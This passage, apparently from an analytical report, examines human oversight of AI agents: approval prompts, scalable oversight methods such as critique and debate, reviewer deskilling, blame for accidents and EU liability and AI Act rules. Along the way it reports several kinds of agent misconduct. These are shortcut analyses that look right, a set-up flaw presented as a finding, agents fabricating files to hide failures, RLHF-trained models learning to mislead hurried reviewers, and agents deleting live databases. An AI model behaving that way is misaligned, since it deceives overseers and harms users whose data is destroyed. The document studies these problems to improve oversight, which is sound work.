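To see why the method matters, suppose three flies slow down by 1, 5 and 9 millimetres a second when the light comes on. An agent that looks only at the middle fly will report 5, which is also the average. If the next three slow down by 1, 5 and 15, the average is 7, but the agent will still report 5. Using one fly also hides how much the flies differ, which the scientists need to know to tell whether the light had a real effect.

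This work was within the researchers' ability, and they recognised the shortcut when they went through the agent's steps. Running the agent's code on several groups of flies might have exposed the problem without anyone reading the code, because the shortcut would fail whenever the chosen fly was unusual.

Reviewers can also ask for a method they can follow. Another task in the same laboratory was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher, Ryo, could use a simple cutoff that counted a leg as planted if it moved slower than 20 millimetres a second. A trained classifier could have taken more into account, such as the fly's posture and the neighbouring frames of video. Ryo accepted that method as valid too, but he could see the cutoff on a graph and compare it with the leg's movement.

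That choice may sacrifice some accuracy to make the work easier to check, and it doesn't rule out one-frame errors, which can be hard to see in a plot. These can happen when an agent passes data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. A programmer who suspects such an error can easily test for it.

### What experts find when they have time

Experts can still find serious faults in the work of frontier agents, at least in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus money for computing. The unpublished papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading AI conference.

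The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, but their judgment was faulty. One agent tried a few ways to detect when a model's data had changed, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal inside the model could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

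The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, so the scores could be too harsh. But their complaints were specific, and the agents' own reviewing software flagged many of the same problems.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar exercise at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The exercise involved six models and 11 tasks drawn from the group's own work, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The two leading models met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its staff. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do, but the graders recognised them as a flaw in the set-up.

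Newer models haven't changed the overall result. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees in November, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

These experts were checking work that they could have done better themselves. The results show that some of the work agents produce isn't yet beyond the best human reviewers, but not that people can check work beyond their own ability. Epoch also removed a basic charting task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first attempt. As models master more tasks, a test built this way will be left with the ones where people can still find fault.

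Most reviewers have far less time and knowledge than these experts did. Kirgis and colleagues cite two occasions when the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Those reviewers were judging human work in their own field, and they had far more time than a developer answering a permission prompt, who usually has seconds.

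The remaining faults may also be getting harder to spot. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the weaknesses of Anthropic's newest model are harder to describe because they are no longer just simple errors or made-up facts. A reviewer needs much more knowledge to notice that an experiment addresses the wrong question than to look up a fact.

### Using AI to help a weaker judge

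AI can help people look for faults they might miss alone. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a weaker judge supervise a stronger system, usually by using other AI models. These methods usually leave the decision to a person, whereas Claude Code's auto mode replaces the reviewer with software.

The simplest method is critique, where a model lists possible faults and a person decides which are real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people identified about 50% more flaws in summaries with this help. A critic can also invent faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that people working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs in code as the critic alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did.

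The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues could have benefited from such a partner. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their self-reviews never recommended acceptance, and they included criticisms that the experts later considered the most damaging. One was that the traits under study were "hand-picked", which the human reviewer also wrote. But the software listed serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A person could have decided which criticisms mattered. The software might also have rejected any paper, since it was never tested on a good one.

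A critic may also be biased towards AI work. Hong reports that in Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better work by people. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, two agents consulted an outside review tool that recommended accepting early drafts, and both gave its praise too much weight.

#### How debate is supposed to work

Debate goes further than critique by letting the side being criticised reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The judge doesn't have to examine the whole problem, because each debater is trying to win and so has a reason to find the weakest point in the other's case.

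In the fruit-fly example, one system would defend the final figures and the other would attack them. If the attacker said the code used data from only one fly, the defender would have to concede or point to the line that averages the others. The judge would then have to check only that line, not the whole analysis.

Debate works only if a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, describe how this condition can fail. A dishonest debater can build an argument from a great many plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may be sure the argument fails somewhere but unable to say where, and the judge has no reason to believe an objection that doesn't name a step.

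#### Experiments with human judges

Early tests of debate were disappointing. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that two rounds of argument didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Later experiments allowed longer exchanges, in which debaters quoted from a story that the judge couldn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters were human, and judges got 84% of questions right after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

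In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI systems debate before human judges. The judges answered 88% of questions correctly with a debate and 60% without help. More persuasive debaters also led judges to the truth more often. This is encouraging because people worry that a persuasive system will be able to convince judges of anything.

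But the judges in these experiments lacked only the story, and anyone could have answered the questions by reading it. The results show that debate is a good way to pass information to someone who lacks it. They are much weaker evidence that debate would help someone follow reasoning that is too hard for them.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested a different handicap in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using judges who already held strong views about COVID-19. The judges assessed factual claims about 10% more accurately with debate than with a single AI adviser, but those who were initially sceptical of mainstream science improved less than others. Judging claims despite strong prior views is still different from judging work in a field the judge has never learned.

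#### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how oversight changes as the supervised system pulls ahead. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they treat it as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent that is trying to get something past it. They rate the players with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. If both sides have a rating for the game in question, the weaker side's chance of winning is:

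chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

Equal players each win half the time. A player 100 points behind wins 36% of games, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game. In the model, a player's rating for the game stays flat while the player is too weak to play it properly, then climbs steadily with general ability, and flattens again once the player has mastered it. Engels and colleagues fitted this pattern to language models playing four games. When the opponent's general rating was 400 points higher, the model predicted these chances of successful oversight:

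| Game | Chance that the weaker overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| War games | 9.4% |

The figure for hidden backdoors is the most relevant to coding agents, and it is low. But the opponents in these games were trying to deceive the overseer, and most agents doing ordinary work are not. Every player, including the overseer, was a language model, so the percentages don't measure what a human reviewer would catch.

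One way to handle a large gap in ability is to divide it into smaller ones. A person checks a slightly stronger model, that model checks a stronger one, and so on. This works only if every check succeeds. If each check succeeded a hypothetical 90% of the time and failures were independent, a chain of four would succeed about 66% of the time. The chain also has to start with a person who can check the first model.

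### How reviewers may lose the skill to check

The gap can also widen because the person's skills decline. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But taking over requires practice, which operators no longer get once the work is automated. They may therefore need the most training on the best systems, because those require the least intervention.

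Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant had learned their skills by running it by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. She pointed out that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, the person can't check the decision as it happens. They can judge only whether the result seems acceptable.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Supervising an AI agent relies much more on this kind of thinking than on manual control.

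*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on doctors in Poland whose clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths. Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. This wasn't a randomised experiment, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

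People who use AI while learning a new skill may never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to write programs with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. The experiment was randomised but measured learning over a short session, and developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more.

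Mitchell and colleagues combine Bainbridge's argument with recent studies of AI use and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of their evidence supports only a weaker claim. For example, they cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, which may only mean that the task took less effort at the time. None of the studies described here tracked whether people who supervise agents catch fewer errors after months of doing it.

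People might also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is still changing. This difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they won't adapt. Experienced users may learn where a particular agent tends to make mistakes, even as their own coding skills decline.

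Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers have people regularly do the work without AI, and that they give reviewing jobs to those with the relevant expertise. These measures would use up some of the time that agents save, and they would not help with work that was beyond the reviewer's ability from the start.

### Could agents learn to win approval?

If developers train agents on approvals from tired reviewers, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, the damage could grow with each new model. Its plans would be easier to skim, so people would check them even less. This happens, even if nobody intends it, whenever developers reward approval and assume that they are rewarding quality.

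The steps in this argument have very different support:

| Step | How well supported is it? |
|---|---|
| People check less carefully after many approvals | Partly shown. The catch rate fell later in sessions in Anthropic's experiment, but the figures came from different people |
| Developers train models on human approval | Shown for ratings of answers. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that developers train agents on users' answers to permission prompts |
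| Such training can make wrong work more convincing | Shown for reading questions and short programs |
| More convincing agents make reviewers still less careful, and the cycle repeats | Conjecture |

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, provides the evidence for the third step. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers trained models this way and then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for reading questions and 18.3% for programming.

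Some of the programs had become harder to read, and some were wrong but still passed the evaluators' tests. The models learned to write such programs even though the reviewers were only short of time, not tired. But the experiment covered only single answers. If an agent deletes the wrong database, someone will probably complain, however well the agent described its plan.

We still don't know whether agents learn the same habits from their users. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that companies must deal with the risk that reinforcement learning will lead agents to evade oversight. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for instance by fabricating files. That shows that agents can deceive the people they work for, but not that approvals taught them to.

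Some evidence points the other way. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the records of their research agents and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better case. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results didn't hold up. The agents' papers were still poor and very hard to read, which one would not expect if the agents had learned to please a hurried reviewer.

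Developers also increasingly use AI feedback in place of human ratings. Mitchell and colleagues worry that this gives people less chance to correct a model. Using AI feedback would also weaken the loop they describe, because approvals from tired reviewers would have less influence on the model. But a model that learns to satisfy an AI judge could develop faults that the judge shares.

Mitchell and colleagues would let developers train on approvals only if they also measured how good the approvals were. One way to measure this is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether people catch them. A developer could repeat this test with each new version of the agent, using the same errors and similar reviewers. If people caught fewer errors as the agent's plans became smoother, that would be the first direct evidence for the part of the argument that is still conjecture.

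## Do approval prompts reassure people and shift the blame?

Anthropic's coding study tested only the performance claim. Evidence on whether prompts reassure people or shift the blame comes from past accidents, companies' announcements, contracts and liability law.

### How pilots took the blame for Flight 447

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from accidents in which people and machines shared control. One was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed all 228 people on board.

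Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so two junior pilots suddenly had to fly the plane without some of the protections that normally prevent a stall. One pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The other tried to take over, but neither could tell from the controls what the other was doing. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated its own reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

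Elish accepts that the pilots could have saved the plane, but they had only partial control over what happened. Airbus had designed the controls and warnings. It had also begun replacing that type of sensor because of icing, but this plane still had the old ones. French investigators listed poor system feedback and training among the causes, along with the crew's responses. American news reports focused on the crew, and a CNN story mentioned the known sensor problem only in its second half.

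Elish traces part of this to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Even if the handover causes the accident, the autopilot has met its standard, and only the pilot seems to have failed. US rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls.

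Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician entered certain commands too quickly, the machine released radiation while indicating that it hadn't. The press blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries.

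Her comparison suggests that operators are most exposed to blame when an accident becomes news at once and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it. An approved permission prompt is good evidence that the user had such a chance, even if they were unlikely to notice the danger. Elish describes a similar 2015 proposal by Tesla to have drivers "sign off" on automatic lane changes by using the turn signal. That check could be useful because a driver can look for other cars, whereas a developer often has no equivalent way to see what a command will do.

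Elish chose a few cases to illustrate her idea, and she writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, rather than legal liability. Her cases show that operators can become moral crumple zones, but not how often they do. The accidents at Replit and PocketOS don't help much with this question because nobody approved the deletions.

### What companies tell users about control

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) promised users that "you're always in control" and that ChatGPT would ask permission before consequential actions. This second assurance was weaker than it sounds. OpenAI explained further down that it had trained ChatGPT to ask, so users relied on the model to recognise when an action was consequential. For some tasks, such as sending emails, OpenAI also required active supervision, which it called "Watch Mode".

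Alongside its reassurances, OpenAI warned in the announcement that the agent was riskier overall than its earlier products, and advised users to weigh the risks before giving the agent information. Passi and Singh object that OpenAI made the user the responsible party.

OpenAI's wording is evidence of what the company wanted users to believe, but the legitimation claim also requires that people believed it and accepted more risk as a result. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because many Claude Code users turn permission prompts off and so evidently don't need them to feel comfortable with the agent.

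Prompts may matter more to the people who decide whether an organisation can use an agent. A security manager might allow one because it asks for approval, without knowing that staff have turned the prompts off. At least one company, Gusto, did notice the problem and, according to Anthropic, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

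Researchers could test the legitimation claim directly by describing the same agent to three groups of managers and asking which systems they would let it use. The first group would be told that a person approves risky actions. The second would be told this and also that people in a test caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The third would be told nothing about human review. If the first group granted much more access than the other two, the promise of review would be giving false assurance.

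Anthropic gave its customers that 13.6% figure in an August 2026 article. Companies rarely publish such a bad result for their own safeguard, though Anthropic had a replacement ready. Anyone who read the article had good reason to stop relying on permission prompts.

But people's poor performance also became an argument for trusting the software. Anthropic wrote that it had tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That is a low standard if the average user misses most of the commands that are clearly dangerous. A company choosing an agent needs to know whether it can tolerate the software's misses, given what the agent can access. Software that is far better than a tired developer could still miss too many dangerous commands to be used on a hospital's live database.

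Some of the reassurance therefore now comes from the software rather than the person. This reassurance is less misleading than OpenAI's "always in control" promise, because Anthropic gave a number that other researchers can test and warned that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. OpenAI's promise is too vague to test in the same way.

The new reassurance already extends to products that the published evidence doesn't cover. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the data in the article covered only Claude Code. An office worker using another Claude app therefore can't assume that auto mode will catch 89% of dangerous actions.

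### When is it fair to blame the user?

Judges and caseworkers seldom choose the algorithms they use, and they can't switch them off. A developer who uses an agent at home has usually chosen it, benefits from its speed and can decide how much to supervise it. If that developer turns off the approval prompts, gives the agent the password to a live database and stops watching, it seems fair to hold them partly responsible for any damage, because they understood the risk at least roughly and took it to save time.

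Approving a dangerous command by mistake is different from knowingly removing a safeguard. After Anthropic's study, a company that relies on users to catch dangerous commands should expect most users to miss them, so it seems harsh to blame only whichever user saw the prompt. It would be harsher in a case like the leaked invoices, where nothing in the prompt looked wrong.

Users also can't see or change how an agent works. They can restrict its access, but only the developer of the underlying model can retrain it to stop proposing dangerous commands. Users can block those commands, but they are less responsible for the agent's faults than a car owner is for poor maintenance.

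At work, the employer may have chosen the settings instead of the user. Claude Code lets administrators set a default mode or turn auto mode off, and Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An employee whose settings were chosen this way is much closer to a caseworker, and the employer has made some of the most important decisions.

Passi and Singh would divide responsibility between the companies that build agents and those that deploy them. They recommend that employers assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. They also want deployers to have access to incident records and an independent review. Those records could help an employee show that an approval prompt had left out information they needed to refuse the request.

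An agent may harm someone other than the user or the employer. A customer whose files it destroys, for example, didn't choose the agent and had no chance to refuse the action. That customer may care less about how fairly the user and the vendor divide the blame than about whether one of them has to pay.

### How responsible do overseers feel?

People who can only accept or reject a machine's choice may feel less responsible for it. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each situation, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system left all six actions available to one group and greyed out all but four, two or one for the others.

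The system never removed the correct action, except in the last situation, where every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were. Those with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, but the other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Participants with one action also made the most accurate decisions, since the AI had effectively chosen for them.

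Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between groups, even though some groups felt less responsible themselves. The results for the AI's responsibility are less clear, because the abstract reports no change but the results section reports a difference between people with one option and people with six.

A permission prompt resembles the one-option condition, since it usually offers one action to approve or refuse. But in the experiment, rejecting every action couldn't save the drone, and participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Refusing an agent's command usually prevents the harm, so a developer may feel more responsible than participants in that condition did.

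The experiment measured how overseers judged themselves, but the blame claim is mainly about how other people judge them, and the two judgments could easily conflict. A user might click "approve" feeling that the agent had made the decision, then find that an employer treats the click as proof that the user was responsible. To test the claim, researchers could describe the same accident to managers or mock jurors, varying only whether the user had approved the action, and ask them to divide the blame.

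### What users agree to in the contract

Companies' terms make users responsible for an agent's actions whether or not the user approved them. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all "Actions", which include software manipulation and data processing that Claude does on their behalf. The terms also warn that actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

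OpenAI updated its terms on September 30, 2026, to cover autonomous agents it calls Dots. ConductAtlas reports that users must give the agents clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what they do. Users are also liable for transactions the agents make for them. A user who runs several agents overnight could find it very hard to monitor them as required.

xAI's consumer terms put the risk on the user and cap the company's liability, according to a comparison of AI providers' terms by Loyal Agents. The comparison also notes that a company selling an agent built on someone else's model can accept more responsibility in its own contract. The terms for consumers are therefore a poor guide to what a large business customer might negotiate.

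Vendors' terms are strong evidence that vendors try to shift responsibility to users, but weak evidence that approval prompts cause the shift. Under Anthropic's terms, a user is responsible even for an action that the automated reviewer approved while the user was asleep. Replacing human review with better software may therefore reduce accidents without changing who is responsible for those that still happen.

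A contract can settle what the user and the vendor owe each other, but a third party who never agreed to it can still sue.

### What changes in EU law in December 2026

EU law is about to make it easier for some injured people to claim compensation from software makers. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't negligent, and the final text (Council of the European Union, 2024) explicitly includes software as a product. The European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal in February 2025, so Law360 expects the Directive to be the main standard for AI-related product liability for the foreseeable future.

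Member states have until December 9 to put the Directive into national law, and some will probably be late. By about August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

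Agents released before the change stay under the old rules unless they are substantially modified. The Directive treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the modification is a software update. An update that gave an existing agent new and riskier abilities could therefore bring it under the new rules.

The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, the person may need to show only that a defect was likely. A manufacturer can't make a defective product safe just by adding warnings. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, and the Directive's introduction gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration.

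That example closely resembles approval fatigue. A lawyer for someone harmed by an agent could cite Anthropic's study to argue that the agent's maker should have expected a user to approve a dangerous command after dozens of harmless ones. The maker could reply that no agent is perfect and occasional dangerous proposals don't make one defective. A court might also look at the automated reviewer, because the Directive requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so.

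The effect of a user's approval depends on who suffers the harm:

| Harm after a user approves an action | Can the Directive cover it, if the agent was defective? | Effect of the approval on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent destroys the user's family photos | Yes | A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the user was at fault |
| The agent destroys another person's private files | Yes | Usually none |
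| The agent deletes a company's live database | No, because only people can claim, not companies | Doesn't arise |
| The agent deletes a freelancer's client records | No, because the data were for professional use | Doesn't arise |

When a defective agent harms a third party, the maker can't reduce the compensation it owes by pointing to the user's approval, unless the victim was responsible for that user. Nor can it limit its liability to the victim by contract. This is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone, although the maker may still be able to recover some of the money from the user under national law.

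The Directive does little to protect the business users who have the most to lose from coding agents. PocketOS couldn't have used it to claim compensation for its deleted database. A company in that position would have to rely on its contract or on other national law, where having approved the action might count heavily against it.

No court has ruled under the new rules, because they don't apply until December 9. Older liability law already covers some harm from agents, but it isn't clear whether any court or regulator has applied it in a case about an action that a user approved. The first such case will probably depend on what the prompt showed and whether an ordinary user could have recognised the danger.

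## What follows for laws that require human oversight?

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some AI agents, mainly through Article 14. Companies don't have to comply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the technical standards that will explain how to comply are still in draft. Regulators therefore have time to take the evidence about agents into account.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

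Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that assess job applicants. It mostly binds the provider, the party that develops the system. The current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.

This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Some of the damage agents have done falls outside that purpose. The deletion of PocketOS's database, for example, caused a mainly commercial loss.

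Oversight must also match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system, set out measures for the deployer (the party that uses the system in its own work) to take, or do both. A more autonomous agent presumably needs stronger oversight, but the Act doesn't specify what kind.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must also enable overseers to stop the system safely and to do four other things. All four can be difficult with an agent:

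| What overseers must be able to do | An example of the difficulty |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | Magentic-One's agents produced 7,230 words of log to name two cities |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Only 8.6% of people who had seen a general warning noticed that their agent was compromised |
| Interpret the output correctly | The fruit-fly agent reached an acceptable number by a faulty method |
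| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | PocketOS's agent deleted the database in nine seconds, and nobody there could undo it |

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Someone who uses an agent only in private life isn't a deployer and has none of these duties.

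The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight properly. A chart shows whom to blame after a failure, but not whether that person has the time or knowledge to prevent one.

### Which agents the rules cover

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The start date for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The start date for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

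The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and models already cover them, and describes the Commission's thinking as preliminary. An agent is therefore high-risk only if its intended use is high-risk.

Nannini and colleagues applied this to common types of agent. An agent that screens and ranks job applicants is high-risk. One that processes invoices usually isn't, but becomes high-risk if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. A general coding agent usually isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to most of the permission prompts that researchers have studied.

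Some general-purpose agents may count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any purpose and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted them. An office agent whose maker says it can do any desk job could therefore count as high-risk. However, the guidelines were still a draft in May, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

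An employer that uses a general agent to rank applicants could also take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the system's intended purpose. A small firm would then be responsible for designing effective oversight of an agent whose underlying model it can't change.

Human review usually doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft guidelines treat oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point to an exception for some systems that aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to such a system anyway. The legitimation claim applies here, because a promise of review would exempt the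 system from other safeguards. An agent that ranks applicants couldn't use the exception, since the Act denies it to systems that profile people.

Separate rules apply to the models that agents run on. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a group that includes the most capable ones, must assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it belongs to this group.

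Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, these providers should consider whether a model can operate autonomously, plan far ahead or evade human oversight, what tools it can access, and how much oversight it will have in use. The Code's possible safeguards include ways to identify agents and monitor incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to review an agent's individual actions. A coding agent's model can therefore be subject to the Act's strictest rules for models while no rule governs the developer who answers its permission prompts.

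### Does a person have to approve each action?

Article 14 requires prior human approval in only one situation. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate.

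A second reviewer may add little if they defer to the first. In the London police trial, officers on the street never turned down a stop that staff in the van had ordered. Two reviewers who each caught half of the errors independently would catch 75% together, but only half if the second always agreed with the first.

For other high-risk systems, Nannini and colleagues read the Act as saying that whether an agent's actions need prior approval depends on the provider's risk assessment. They argue that reviewing the agent's work afterwards isn't enough if an irreversible action, such as sending an email or changing a live database, would leave an unacceptable risk. In those cases they recommend confirmation prompts, ways to undo actions where possible, and limits the deployer can adjust.

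They also suggest reducing delays by letting the agent continue with any steps that don't depend on the action awaiting approval. A hiring agent waiting for approval to send one rejection, for instance, could keep arranging interviews with other candidates. This would remove one reason for people to turn prompts off, but it wouldn't help them recognise a bad rejection.

The draft European standard on human oversight also leaves room for other methods. Its table of contents, in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by DIN, Germany's standards body, lists three kinds of measure: reviewing work afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. The draft has clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers, and what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. If the final version keeps this structure, a provider could probably comply without asking a person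 to approve each action.

The standard matters because a provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to DIN, the public could comment on the oversight draft until October 7, 2026. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), has issued its own practical guide and plans to update it as the standards develop.

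### Can an automated reviewer count as oversight?

Software alone can't satisfy Article 14, because the Act requires oversight by people, but it can help them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that technology may support. They would judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

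They also distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where people study results over time and change the system. A company could let an automated reviewer block an agent's actions while staff oversaw the agent indirectly, by testing the reviewer every week and tightening its rules.

It isn't clear that a court would accept this arrangement on its own. Article 14 says overseers must be able to disregard or override the system's output "in any particular situation". People who saw only weekly results couldn't do that, so the company would probably also have to let someone intervene in a live run.

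Replacing the software with a person would be a bad way to comply with the Act, because the software caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's coding study. The Act lets providers keep the software and also give a person a veto. Of the study's 1,053 dangerous commands, people blocked only six that the software had allowed, so adding this veto would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. Requiring a person would therefore have improved safety very little in that setting, though a person might add more where they have information that the software lacks.

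### Is it enough to know about automation bias?

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. The easiest way to comply would be to add a paragraph to the manual, but the evidence gives little reason to expect this to work. When Gaudeul and colleagues warned recruiters and lenders that relying on an AI could lead them to discriminate, they still followed its advice as often as others followed the advice of a fair system.

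Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice alone wouldn't meet the legal requirement either. They think providers have to check whether their measures against automation bias work, because Article 14 says people must be able to oversee the system effectively. This is a plausible reading, but no court has confirmed it, and the clause on automation bias mentions only awareness.

Another difficulty is that the clause addresses the provider, who controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider can change the interface and instructions, but the deployer decides how many requests each person reviews, how much time they have and what other work they must do. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore read Article 26 as requiring deployers to deal with the causes they control.

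The duty would also be hard to enforce. A single wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, because a careful person can make the same mistake. A court would need a pattern of decisions, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions people worked under. Time stamps could help. If 200 complicated requests were approved at one second each, a court could infer that nobody had read them.

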